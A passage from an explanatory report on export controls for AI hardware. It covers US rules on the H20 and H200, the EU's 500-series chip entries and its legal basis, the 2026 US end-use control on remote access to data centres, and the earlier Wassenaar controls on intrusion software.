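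The H20 decision did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Trump administration signalled it might allow sales again as part of a trade truce with China. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Meanwhile, Chinese officials had begun to discourage companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 and the January 2026 line

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the government. JD Supra traces the January 2026 review rule to that announcement. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It presumes denial for chips above either figure.

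Two existing products fall within the limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X comes to about 20,800 and 6,000, which puts it 1 per cent below the TPP limit. BIS named both chips in the rule but did not explain why it chose these limits.

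The Bureau of Industry and Security had evidently learned from the H20, because several of the conditions would hinder a chip designed to sit just below the line. The most important condition caps the computing power that an exporter sends to China in a given product at half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product. A model made only for China has no American customers, so its cap would be zero.

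BIS also made it harder to hide performance. For a case-by-case review, a US laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. The exporter must explain any change in the specifications since launch. Any bandwidth between the processor and its memory that does not count towards link speed must count towards the memory total, so a maker cannot relabel memory traffic as something else.

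An exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American buyers need, that the chips have no military use, and that it has told BIS of any remote users in China and seven other countries. The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips from Taiwanese factories have to pass through America first, where the government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

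Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made much the same case. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

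Kessler told Congress in July that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the obstacle was mostly on the Chinese side, because Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and was issuing import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

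Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, before stopping. On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive a week earlier, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The review rule is still in force in December 2026, so Nvidia has a route under US rules for selling the H200 to China but is not using it.

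### Evasion or compliance?

American officials have described the redesigned chips as a way round the controls. BIS wrote in the 2023 rule that it was adding performance density "to prevent technical workarounds". In December of that year the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut line so that it could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But Nvidia sold the H20 for more than a year before it needed a licence.

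Nvidia has maintained that it met a clear test set by the government. Press accounts often put it the same way, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) called the H20 a product explicitly designed to comply. BIS came close to conceding the point in 2023. When a commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the bureau replied that such programmes are "designed to follow the rules as they are written".

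Nvidia has the better legal argument. US rules forbid acting with intent to evade a licence requirement, but a chip below the threshold didn't need a licence, and BIS responded to the A800, H800 and H20 with a new rule or a notice rather than a penalty. The officials are right about the purpose of these chips, though. An H20 uses as much advanced silicon as an H100 but does 15 per cent of the arithmetic, and Nvidia would have had no reason to make it without the threshold.

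For judging the definition, it matters more whether the government wanted the chips it left uncontrolled to reach China. The 2023 rule made clear that it did not want China to have the H800. The RTX 4090D seems to be the opposite case, since it is a gaming card of the sort that BIS had chosen to exclude. The government's position on the H20 changed even though the chip did not, as the same administration restricted it in April 2025 and relented in July. A better-worded entry would not have settled whether China should have it.

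Any published threshold gives a chip maker a reason to cut back the feature it limits and keep everything else. This is easiest when an entry joins its tests with "and", as in 2022, because the maker can stay below whichever threshold matters least to its customers. Redesign also gives makers more time to sell to China. BIS refused to delay the 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the delay to stockpile equipment and components. But the redesigned A800 then stayed on sale for about a year, and the H20 for longer.

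Joining the tests with "or", as in the thresholds that Intel passed on, closes most of these gaps, because a chip has to stay under every limit to escape the controls. It also affects more products that nobody was worried about. In August 2025 Nvidia released a new version of its Chinese gaming card, the RTX 5090D, with a quarter less memory and with memory bandwidth cut from 1,792 gigabytes per second to 1,344, just under the limit of 1,400.

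## How do the Wassenaar and EU lists treat AI hardware?

BIS was able to rewrite its AI chip entry a year after introducing it because no other government had to agree. Changes to the Wassenaar list require consensus among its 42 members, including Russia. Russia can therefore block the addition of advanced computing, even if other members want to keep it from the Russian armed forces.

### What the members could agree on

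Wassenaar members still agree on some changes to the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports that they adopted controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal powders used in advanced 3D printers. They also clarified some older entries, including one on the coated wafers used to make chips. The 2025 changes, summarised in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), mostly concerned lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Of the changes announced in the two years, the wafer clarification was the closest to AI hardware.

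The chair reports only what the members agreed, and their talks are confidential, so outsiders cannot see which proposals failed or who opposed them. However, in the memorandum that opens its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), the European Commission attributed the small number of changes in 2024 across the export control groups to Russia's behaviour since its attack on Ukraine. The Wassenaar founding text has no procedure for expelling a member.

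Some Wassenaar members have adopted new controls without the others. In September 2024 BIS added entries for quantum computers and for the technology behind gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest generation of chips. It waived the licence requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The EU followed in November 2025. Britain adopted similar entries a month later, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). In *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade told companies that it planned another round, including advanced computing, for early December 2026. Other Wassenaar members have no duty to control the same goods.

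### Neural networks on the old list

The Wassenaar and EU lists have mentioned neural networks since the 1990s. Entry 3A001.a.9 of the EU's Annex I, which comes from the Wassenaar list, consists only of the words "Neural network integrated circuits", with no threshold or definition. Read literally, it covers the processor in almost any recent phone.

The related entry for "neural computers", 4A004.b, shows what the drafters probably had in mind. It covers devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of connections between its parts based on earlier data. Some experimental brain-like chips work this way, but an Nvidia H100 does not, because it stores a network's weights as ordinary numbers in memory and multiplies them. In 2025 the Commission added a note to 3A001.a.9 that refers to a new entry for fast AI processors, which would hardly have been necessary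 if 3A001.a.9 already covered them.

The older limit on computers, which uses Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), comes closer to covering AI hardware. The EU threshold has risen from 29 weighted teraflops in 2020 to 70. A single H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so its APP is at most about 31, well under the limit. A server with eight H100s that share memory exceeds the limit, reaching about 82 even with the lower weight of 0.3.

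Eight A100s reach 69.8 weighted teraflops with the higher weight, just under the limit, before counting the server's CPUs. A maker could also avoid the limit entirely by leaving out the 64-bit circuits.

### The entry for AI processors

The EU's first entry written for AI processors took effect on 15 November 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced all of Annex I. The entry belongs to a new series numbered in the 500s. As Hamamoto (2026) explains in *EU 500-Series Controls Explained*, the third character of an Annex I code shows where the control comes from. A 0 stands for Wassenaar, 1 for the missile regime, 2 for the nuclear suppliers, and 5 for the new series.

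The paragraph numbers within the entries continue Wassenaar's. Paragraph 3A001.a ends at item 14 and 3A501.a begins at item 15, so the new items would fit into the old entry if the Wassenaar members ever agreed on them.

Entry 3A501.a.16 covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The EU calculates TPP exactly as BIS does.

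One of the worked examples is wrong, however. The Commission's note says that 6,000 can be reached with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, but the second comes to 4,800, which is the American threshold. The correct figure is 375 trillion. BIS's own example also has 300 trillion at 16 bits, so the drafters seem to have copied the American note and updated only the 8-bit figure. An exporter who trusted the example would apply for a licence for the A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and is outside the entry.

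| | US: 3A090 and 4A090 | EU: 3A501.a.16 and 4A507 (2025 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Main TPP threshold | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| Performance density | Counts from a TPP of 1,600 | No test |
| Lower tier | Yes (3A090.b) | None |
| Exclusion for chips not meant for data centres | Yes, below a TPP of 4,800 | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3A090.c | No entry in the 500 series |
| Computers | Any that contain a listed chip | Any that contain a listed chip |
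| Destinations that need a licence | Higher-risk country groups and five named countries | All countries outside the EU, with general authorisations for some |

Any company with a data sheet can apply the EU entry in a minute. It doesn't have to measure the die or judge how the maker advertised the chip. The results for some of Nvidia's chips, with rounded figures, are:

| Chip | TPP | Under 3A090.a? | Under 3A501.a.16 (2025 text)? |
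|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,700 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | Yes | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | Yes | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | No | No |
| L4 | 1,940 | Yes | No |

A single high threshold has some of the same effect as the American exclusion for gaming cards, because most such cards are too slow to reach it. This stops working as the cards get faster. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2022, was below the threshold of 6,000, but its 2025 successor is above it, and the EU entry has no wording that would exempt the newer card.

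Because the EU entry has no density test, exporters can still supply several smaller chips in place of one controlled chip, a route BIS closed in 2023. A chip with the H100's density and a TPP of 5,900 would need a die of only about 300 square millimetres. Three of these chips would have a higher combined TPP than one H100, but none would fall under the EU entry. A server full of them would not be controlled either, because 4A507 covers a computer only if at least one of its chips qualifies.

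The drafters could have added the chips together, as they did in another new entry, 3A502.i, which covers circuit boards with field-programmable chips. Buyers can change the wiring of these chips after purchase, and engineers use them to test new processor designs and sometimes to run AI models. The threshold is 1.8 million inputs, counted across all the small logic tables on the board. In the Commission's example, two chips with 150,000 tables each and six inputs per table reach it together.

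A general note to the electronics category narrows the chip entry slightly. A chip of this kind that is specially designed for other equipment takes that equipment's control status. An AI processor made only for an unlisted hospital scanner should therefore need no licence of its own. The rule covers AI processors but not another new item, chips that work near absolute zero.

The gaps matter less in practice than they appear to in the table, because most powerful AI chips in Europe are American designs and remain subject to US rules after export. A German dealer who wants to resell an A100 to a Chinese company needs an American licence, even though Annex I doesn't list the chip. The EU entry matters more for processors that European companies design, and it also lets European authorities make their own decisions about exports of the fastest American ones.

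The 500 series also covers quantum computers, several kinds of chip-making equipment, and the technology for developing or producing gate-all-around chips (3E505). Entry 3E505 includes "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step.

### The 2026 update

The next revision, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, appeared in the Official Journal on 19 November 2026, the day BIS's rule on remote access took effect, and entered into force a day later. According to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), member states began discussing drafts in a Council working party in January and received a revised version in April.

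The additions included some advanced computing circuits and assemblies, such as chips with one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The 2025 entry describes its chips in the same words, so the EU was already controlling such chips at a TPP of 6,000 or more. The new text presumably covers some chips that the old text left out, whether through a lower threshold, a second test or a separate paragraph. *Check your material master* (2026), an exporters' guide from the software company AEB, confirms that the Commission expanded the list of circuits under 3A501 but gives no figures. A company that cleared a chip in 2025 because its TPP was below 6,000 has to check it again.

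AEB's summary also includes equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for making the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, and for cleaning single wafers. These tools are used to make advanced chips, including AI chips. Unlike 3A501, which restricts only what foreign customers can buy, adding this equipment to Annex I restricts what foreign factories can produce.

### How the Commission got round the deadlock

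Article 17 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821 lets the Commission amend Annex I by delegated act. This is a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The amendments must follow commitments that member states "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes", or under treaties. Until 2025, that meant copying decisions the regimes had reached by consensus.

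On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that all of them had accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as enough to update the EU list. Its memorandum states that its power to do so covers commitments that member states have made as Wassenaar members, even if the items are not yet on the Wassenaar list. The Commission had raised this idea in a January 2024 white paper, so that all 27 states would apply the same controls at the same time.

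The wording of Article 17 helps the Commission because it refers to what states have accepted, not to what a regime has decided. A Wassenaar member may control more than the common list requires, and may promise other members that it will.

However, a promise between some members is hardly a commitment of the regime in the ordinary sense. Cyprus also cannot have accepted anything as a member, because it is the only EU state outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The member states seem to have included the word "also" in their message to cover this case.

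The legal case for the 500 series depends on treating its items as Wassenaar commitments that Russia's membership has kept off the Wassenaar list. Article 17 has no provision for items that only the EU wants to control, so the Commission would have exceeded its power if the series were purely an EU initiative. Commentators often describe it that way. Bollhalder (2026), in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, calls the extra items in the 2026 update the EU's own controls, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* also puts them outside what the regimes had agreed. Hamamoto describes the whole series as autonomous.

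The argument has held so far. The 2025 regulation passed its two-month objection period, and the Commission used the same method again in 2026. An exporter could still test the argument by challenging a licence decision in a national court, which can refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

In effect, the EU has replaced a consensus of 42 governments, including Russia, with a consensus of its own 27 members. Because the Commission relied on every member state accepting the change, a single EU government could presumably still hold up a new chip entry.

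Parliament and the Council gave the Commission the power to update the EU list by delegated act for five years from 9 September 2021, and the Commission had to report on its use of that power at least nine months before the period ended. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months late. In it, the Commission counts seven delegated acts and asks for a tacit extension of another five years, which would take effect without a new vote. The Commission adopted the 2026 update on 14 September, a few days after the original period ended, so the newest chip controls depend on that extension.

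### National lists

Article 9 allows a member state, acting alone, to require licences for items not listed in Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes the resulting national lists, and Article 10 lets other member states use them. If Finland lists a chip, a Portuguese exporter also needs a licence to ship the same chip once the Portuguese authorities tell it that the shipment raises a security or human rights concern.

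Lester (2026) reports in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* that three states contributed to the July 2026 compilation. Finland's list covers high-performance circuits such as graphics processors and Google's TPUs, along with related computers and technology. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, lists equipment for lithography, deposition, etching and measurement. Spain's list includes chip-making equipment and quantum computers, as well as ammonium nitrate and surveillance systems.

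Since 3A501 already covers the fastest processors, the Finnish entry adds controls only for chips that 3A501 doesn't cover, such as those below its TPP threshold. An A100 might therefore need a licence for export from Finland but not from Portugal, unless the Portuguese authorities require one. Uniform entries in Annex I were meant to remove such differences, but the differences remain wherever a state wants stricter controls than the others.

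End-use controls also differ between member states. Across the EU, exporters must apply for a licence if they know of a controlled end use or the authorities notify them of one, but member states may extend this duty to exporters who have grounds to suspect one. An information note in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Italy, Austria, Finland and Sweden, among others, have done so, while Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. A Swedish company that suspects a buyer wants unlisted AI servers for a weapons programme must therefore apply for a licence, while a German company with the same suspicion need not unless it learns more or the authorities contact it.

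### Are AI models on either list?

Neither the Wassenaar list nor Annex I has an entry for AI models or their weights. Annex I's computer category covers software specially designed to develop or produce the computers in 4A507, and technology for developing, producing or using them. These controls can cover chip design programs and factory know-how. They do not cover a language model that only runs on such a computer, so a European developer can send the model's weights to a customer abroad without a licence, unless an end-use control or sanctions apply.

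A model could fall under an existing entry if someone specially designed it for a listed purpose. For example, entry 2D352 covers software for certain DNA synthesis machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data, so it might cover an AI model made for such a machine.

Even then, two exclusions would exempt many models from control. The public-domain exclusion would cover most open-weight models. Except for encryption and related security products, Annex I also exempts software that anyone can buy from stock, including online, and install without much help from the seller.

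### The 2026 evaluation

The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it between September 2026 and September 2028. The Commission opened a 12-week public consultation in July, which closed on 15 October. The Commission asked whether the regulation has achieved its objectives and is still fit for purpose, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). It said changes might be needed to deal with new security threats and reduce the administrative burden on companies.

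For AI hardware, these two aims conflict. A density test or a lower TPP threshold would stop buyers from using smaller chips to get around the controls, but companies would have to classify many more products, including gaming cards. The Commission can make such changes by delegated act if the member states first accept the commitments. Amending Article 17 to allow EU-only entries, or to confirm the Commission's reading of it, would require new legislation by Parliament and the Council.

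## How is computing power controlled when no chip crosses a border?

The American and European control-list entries for chips apply when someone ships or resells a chip, not when a customer only uses one. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully imports a thousand H100s and rents them out by the hour. A laboratory in Beijing can send its code and data to Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without anyone exporting a chip to China.

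Chinese companies had good reason to rent computing power, because US rules already stopped their overseas subsidiaries from freely buying advanced chips (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). A Chinese company therefore could not simply equip its own data centre in Singapore, but it could rent capacity in someone else's.

### Cloud access before November 2026

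In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS also took the view that a foreign user could run a program on an American server without an export taking place, provided the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

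By the summer of 2026 this position looked awkward. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using them remotely through a party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS's enforcement arm then began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented such chips, although this was legal.

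Stanciuc also reported doubts about whether BIS could police cloud contracts, because the agency had built its powers around the movement of goods. To settle the matter, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes. The Senate had not passed it by August.

### A control on the chip's use

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly avoids the legal doubt because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an end-use control on the chip, in section 744.24 of the export regulations, rather than redefining renting as an export. BIS requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips are bound for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.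 It decides applications case by case.

The control applies wherever the data centre is. A data centre in Norway needs a licence if it rents enough computing power to a Chinese company, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the covered data centres as being in embargoed countries. The control covers direct and indirect access, and work done "to or for" the company, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller or by having a contractor train the model on the Chinese company's behalf.

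The control covers the processors in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the related ".z" items and the associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory. Any gap in 3A090 is therefore also a gap in this control. The H20 is outside 3A090, so an operator could rent out any number of H20s without triggering the control.

An exporter usually settles the licence question before shipping, but a data centre can change its customers at any time, and BIS had to cover that as well. If the Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and two years later rents 800 of them to a laboratory in Shanghai, no chip moves, but the operator needs a licence because US rules treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

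BIS also removed an exemption for foreign products with little American content. US export rules normally do not apply to a foreign-made item if controlled American parts make up 25 per cent or less of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations. A $10 million computer system with $2 million of American chips could therefore be exempt, and a supplier could bring a system under the limit by adding expensive foreign storage. Under the new control, American chips inside a foreign product remain subject to the rules if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

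The control still applies only when there is an export, a re-export or a transfer abroad. Chips that have never left the United States seem to fall outside it, and BIS's summary of the rule mentions only overseas data centres. Unless some other restriction applies, a Chinese company could then rent computing power in Virginia that a supplier would need a licence to provide in Malaysia.

Data centres that were already serving such customers are a harder case, because their chips arrived before the rule existed. BIS gave them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy more American chips, but much less so for one that already has enough. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

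### What counts as "significant"

A volume of computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The copy of the older regulations at CustomsMobile shows how licence applicants already calculated the aggregate, by adding up the TPP of every chip. Applied to three Nvidia data-centre chips, the threshold works out as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
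|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

Most H100s come in servers of eight, so 95 servers, or 760 chips, reach the limit. This is stricter than BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer, which takes about 2,900 H100s to meet. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, so a data centre providing that cluster today would need a licence.

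The limit might not have stopped V3, which needed 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on DeepSeek's cluster. A customer renting 757 H100s, just below the threshold, could use that many chip-hours in about five months. In a year it could use about 6.6 million, more than twice what V3 needed. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the year would cost about $13 million.

BIS describes a volume of calculation but measures its speed, and the volume also depends on how long the customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that wants 800 H100s for a weekend is above the limit, while one that keeps 750 for three years is below it. A limit on chip-hours would better match the stated aim of restricting the training of advanced models, but operators could not apply it when the chips are shipped, because they would not yet know how long each customer would stay.

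The speed limit constrains frontier developers more, because they need much larger clusters and cannot tolerate delays. Reuters reported that Moonshot had warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen its major release cycles from six months to more than a year.

It is also unclear whether operators should count each customer's use separately or together, because BIS refers to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in others. If the limit applied to each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups could each rent 700 H100s from the same building. A cautious operator would add their use together.

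### Linked data centres

BIS counts "linked data centers" as one so that an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one Chinese customer's machines between two buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if they pool their machines, pass work to one another and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as one system. The links may be purely digital. Two sites with 500 H100s each for Chinese customers are individually below the threshold, but together exceed it if they are linked.

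Most large cloud companies link their sites so that a busy one can pass work to an idle one. A customer whose jobs can run anywhere in the network arguably has access to all of it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from those that serve everyone else. Operators that do so can keep the total computing power available to Chinese customers low and easy to prove.

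Under the same advice, a customer could get round the definition by renting 700 H100s from one company in Thailand and 700 from an unconnected company in Spain. Neither supplier would exceed the limit, and neither would necessarily know about the other. The split barely affects running a finished model, because each site can answer different users. Training a single model is harder because connections between distant sites are slow, but it is possible. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents by having them exchange results only occasionally.

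If the customer connects the two clusters with its own software, they may well count as linked under the rule, but the suppliers would have to find out about the connection. BIS requires suppliers to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which does not reveal what those customers rent elsewhere. BIS could close this gap by counting each customer's computing power across all suppliers. Foreign data centres would then have to report their Chinese customers to a central register, which would be much more intrusive than a licence requirement.

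The test for the customer's nationality also has a weakness, because companies can move their headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did when it left China for Singapore in 2025. The test does not cover a company with Chinese founders, engineers and investors if both its headquarters and its ultimate parent are elsewhere. The due diligence duty takes ownership into account, which helps to expose shell companies but is less useful when a company has really moved.

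### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems" because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to predict which product or video a user will want to see next. Without the exclusion, Alibaba's suppliers would need licences for the computers that sort products for its shoppers in Europe, if there were enough of them.

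This is a function-based definition, like the exclusion for gaming cards in 3A090, but the evidence is much harder to obtain. Anyone can look at how Nvidia designs and advertises a graphics card, whereas customers run private code on rented chips, and a data centre operator usually cannot read that code or has promised not to.

Power consumption and network traffic give an operator some clues about what its chips are running. A recommender that serves shoppers is busiest when they are awake, while training a large language model keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks. But companies also have to train their recommenders, and many newer ones use the same kind of neural network as language models. An operator with only these clues might not be able to tell the two training runs apart.

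A customer could therefore describe a cluster as a recommender and train a language model on it, or use it as described during the day and for another purpose at night. Both uses would be prohibited, and a supplier that knew of them would need a licence. In practice the supplier relies on the customer's statements and a contract that allows inspections. The customer can also easily move the trained model to its own country, because the same rule removed the US control list entry for model weights.

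### The case for and against

In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants the treatment of remote access to match existing controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in similar terms in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The argument is good as far as it goes, since it made little sense to refuse a Chinese company a chip but let it use the same chip by the hour.

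Much of the criticism so far concerns how the government made the rule. The press release credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS also issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. That may help explain why Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the way operators must add up linked sites as key points for companies to raise now.

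China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Within two weeks, Chinese companies had begun to adjust. Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers. Tencent was considering moving as much as half. The start-up Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model.

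These reports suggest that the threshold is low enough to matter to large developers, even if smaller ones can get round it. They are weaker evidence about the definition itself, because the same rule made it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad, and Beijing was already pressing companies to buy domestic hardware. They also show a drawback of the control, which is that money Chinese companies would have paid to data centres full of American chips will now go to Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

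BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the rule applies in the meantime. The deadline for existing data centres is four weeks after the comment period ends, so most operators will have to apply for licences, or drop their Chinese customers, under the present wording.

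## What happened when lists defined software by what it does?

The exclusion for recommender systems depends on what a program is for, which a data centre can hardly check. Governments had already faced this problem when they tried to put software itself on the lists. Software has no physical properties to measure, such as tensile strength or die area, so the drafters described what it does.

### Intrusion software

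In 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control the tools behind commercial spyware. Companies such as Hacking Team in Italy and the British-German Gamma Group were selling governments programs that secretly take over a phone or computer, and some buyers used them against journalists and dissidents. In 2011, protesters who entered an Egyptian state security building found an offer to sell Gamma's product, FinFisher.

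The members first defined "intrusion software" and then listed the things that produce or operate it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) gives the definition in full. Software qualifies if both of these are true:

- Its maker "specially designed" or modified it to escape monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer.
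- It extracts or changes data, or it alters "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the computer follows instructions from outside.

Notes to the definition exclude debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices.

The entries on intrusion software cover systems, equipment and software specially designed for its "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" it, and the technology required to develop it. Intrusion software itself is not listed, so a journalist who carries an infected phone abroad doesn't need a licence. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, experts who took part in the negotiations said they wanted to restrict large commercial spyware systems. They did not mean to restrict exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw and that security researchers use every day.

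The technology entry undid much of that protection. Suppose a researcher in California finds a flaw in a web browser and, to prove it is serious, writes a short program that escapes the browser's sandbox and opens the computer's calculator. This harmless program is intrusion software because it defeats a protective countermeasure and alters the execution path. The researcher could send it to the browser's maker in another country without a licence. But an explanation of how to write it is arguably technology for developing intrusion software, which would need a licence.

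The software entry similarly affected penetration testing, in which a company looks for weak points in its own network by attacking it or paying someone else to. Testers use kits that generate exploits and deliver them to a target, which is what the entry describes.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, warned that the definitions would cause extensive harm to security research and defensive software, and proposed wording that they thought would still protect dissidents. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, traced the problem to the attempt to describe a technical capability without reference to intent. A rocket can be described this way because its range is the same whoever launches it. But attackers and defenders use the same techniques on computers, and often the only difference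 is whether the computer's owner has agreed.

### The American proposal of 2015

The EU copied the Wassenaar entries into Annex I at the end of 2014. BIS published its own version for comment in May 2015, although the law allowed it to skip that step. Its proposed rules for applying the entries went well beyond the common text. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions apart from work for the US government. BIS also planned to presume denial for any product that had or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Applicants might also have had to hand over source code.

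BIS also confirmed the researchers' reading of the entries. It wrote that the entries included penetration testing products and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices".

Google (2015) called the proposal "dangerously broad and vague" and estimated Google would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Its engineers work in many countries and discuss flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems and sometimes face to face. BIS had said in its published answers to questions that information about a flaw and its causes would not be controlled, but Google thought the rule's text didn't guarantee this.

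The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that Britain did not try to control exploits or the reporting of flaws, while the BIS proposal could be read as controlling both (EFF, 2015). This is a fair comparison of the two versions' effects, but both governments started from the same Wassenaar entries. The main differences were how BIS explained the entries and which exclusions it removed, including one for software on general sale.

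BIS received nearly 300 comments and never put the proposal into force. Instead the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to reopen the text. Companies prepared papers for those talks, including Microsoft's *Rethinking "Intrusion Software" Control and Regulation* (2016), and the American delegation brought outside specialists such as the security researcher Katie Moussouris.

### The rewording and the licence exception

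The members agreed in December 2017 to keep the definition of intrusion software and reword the entries that depend on it.

| | 2013 | Since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
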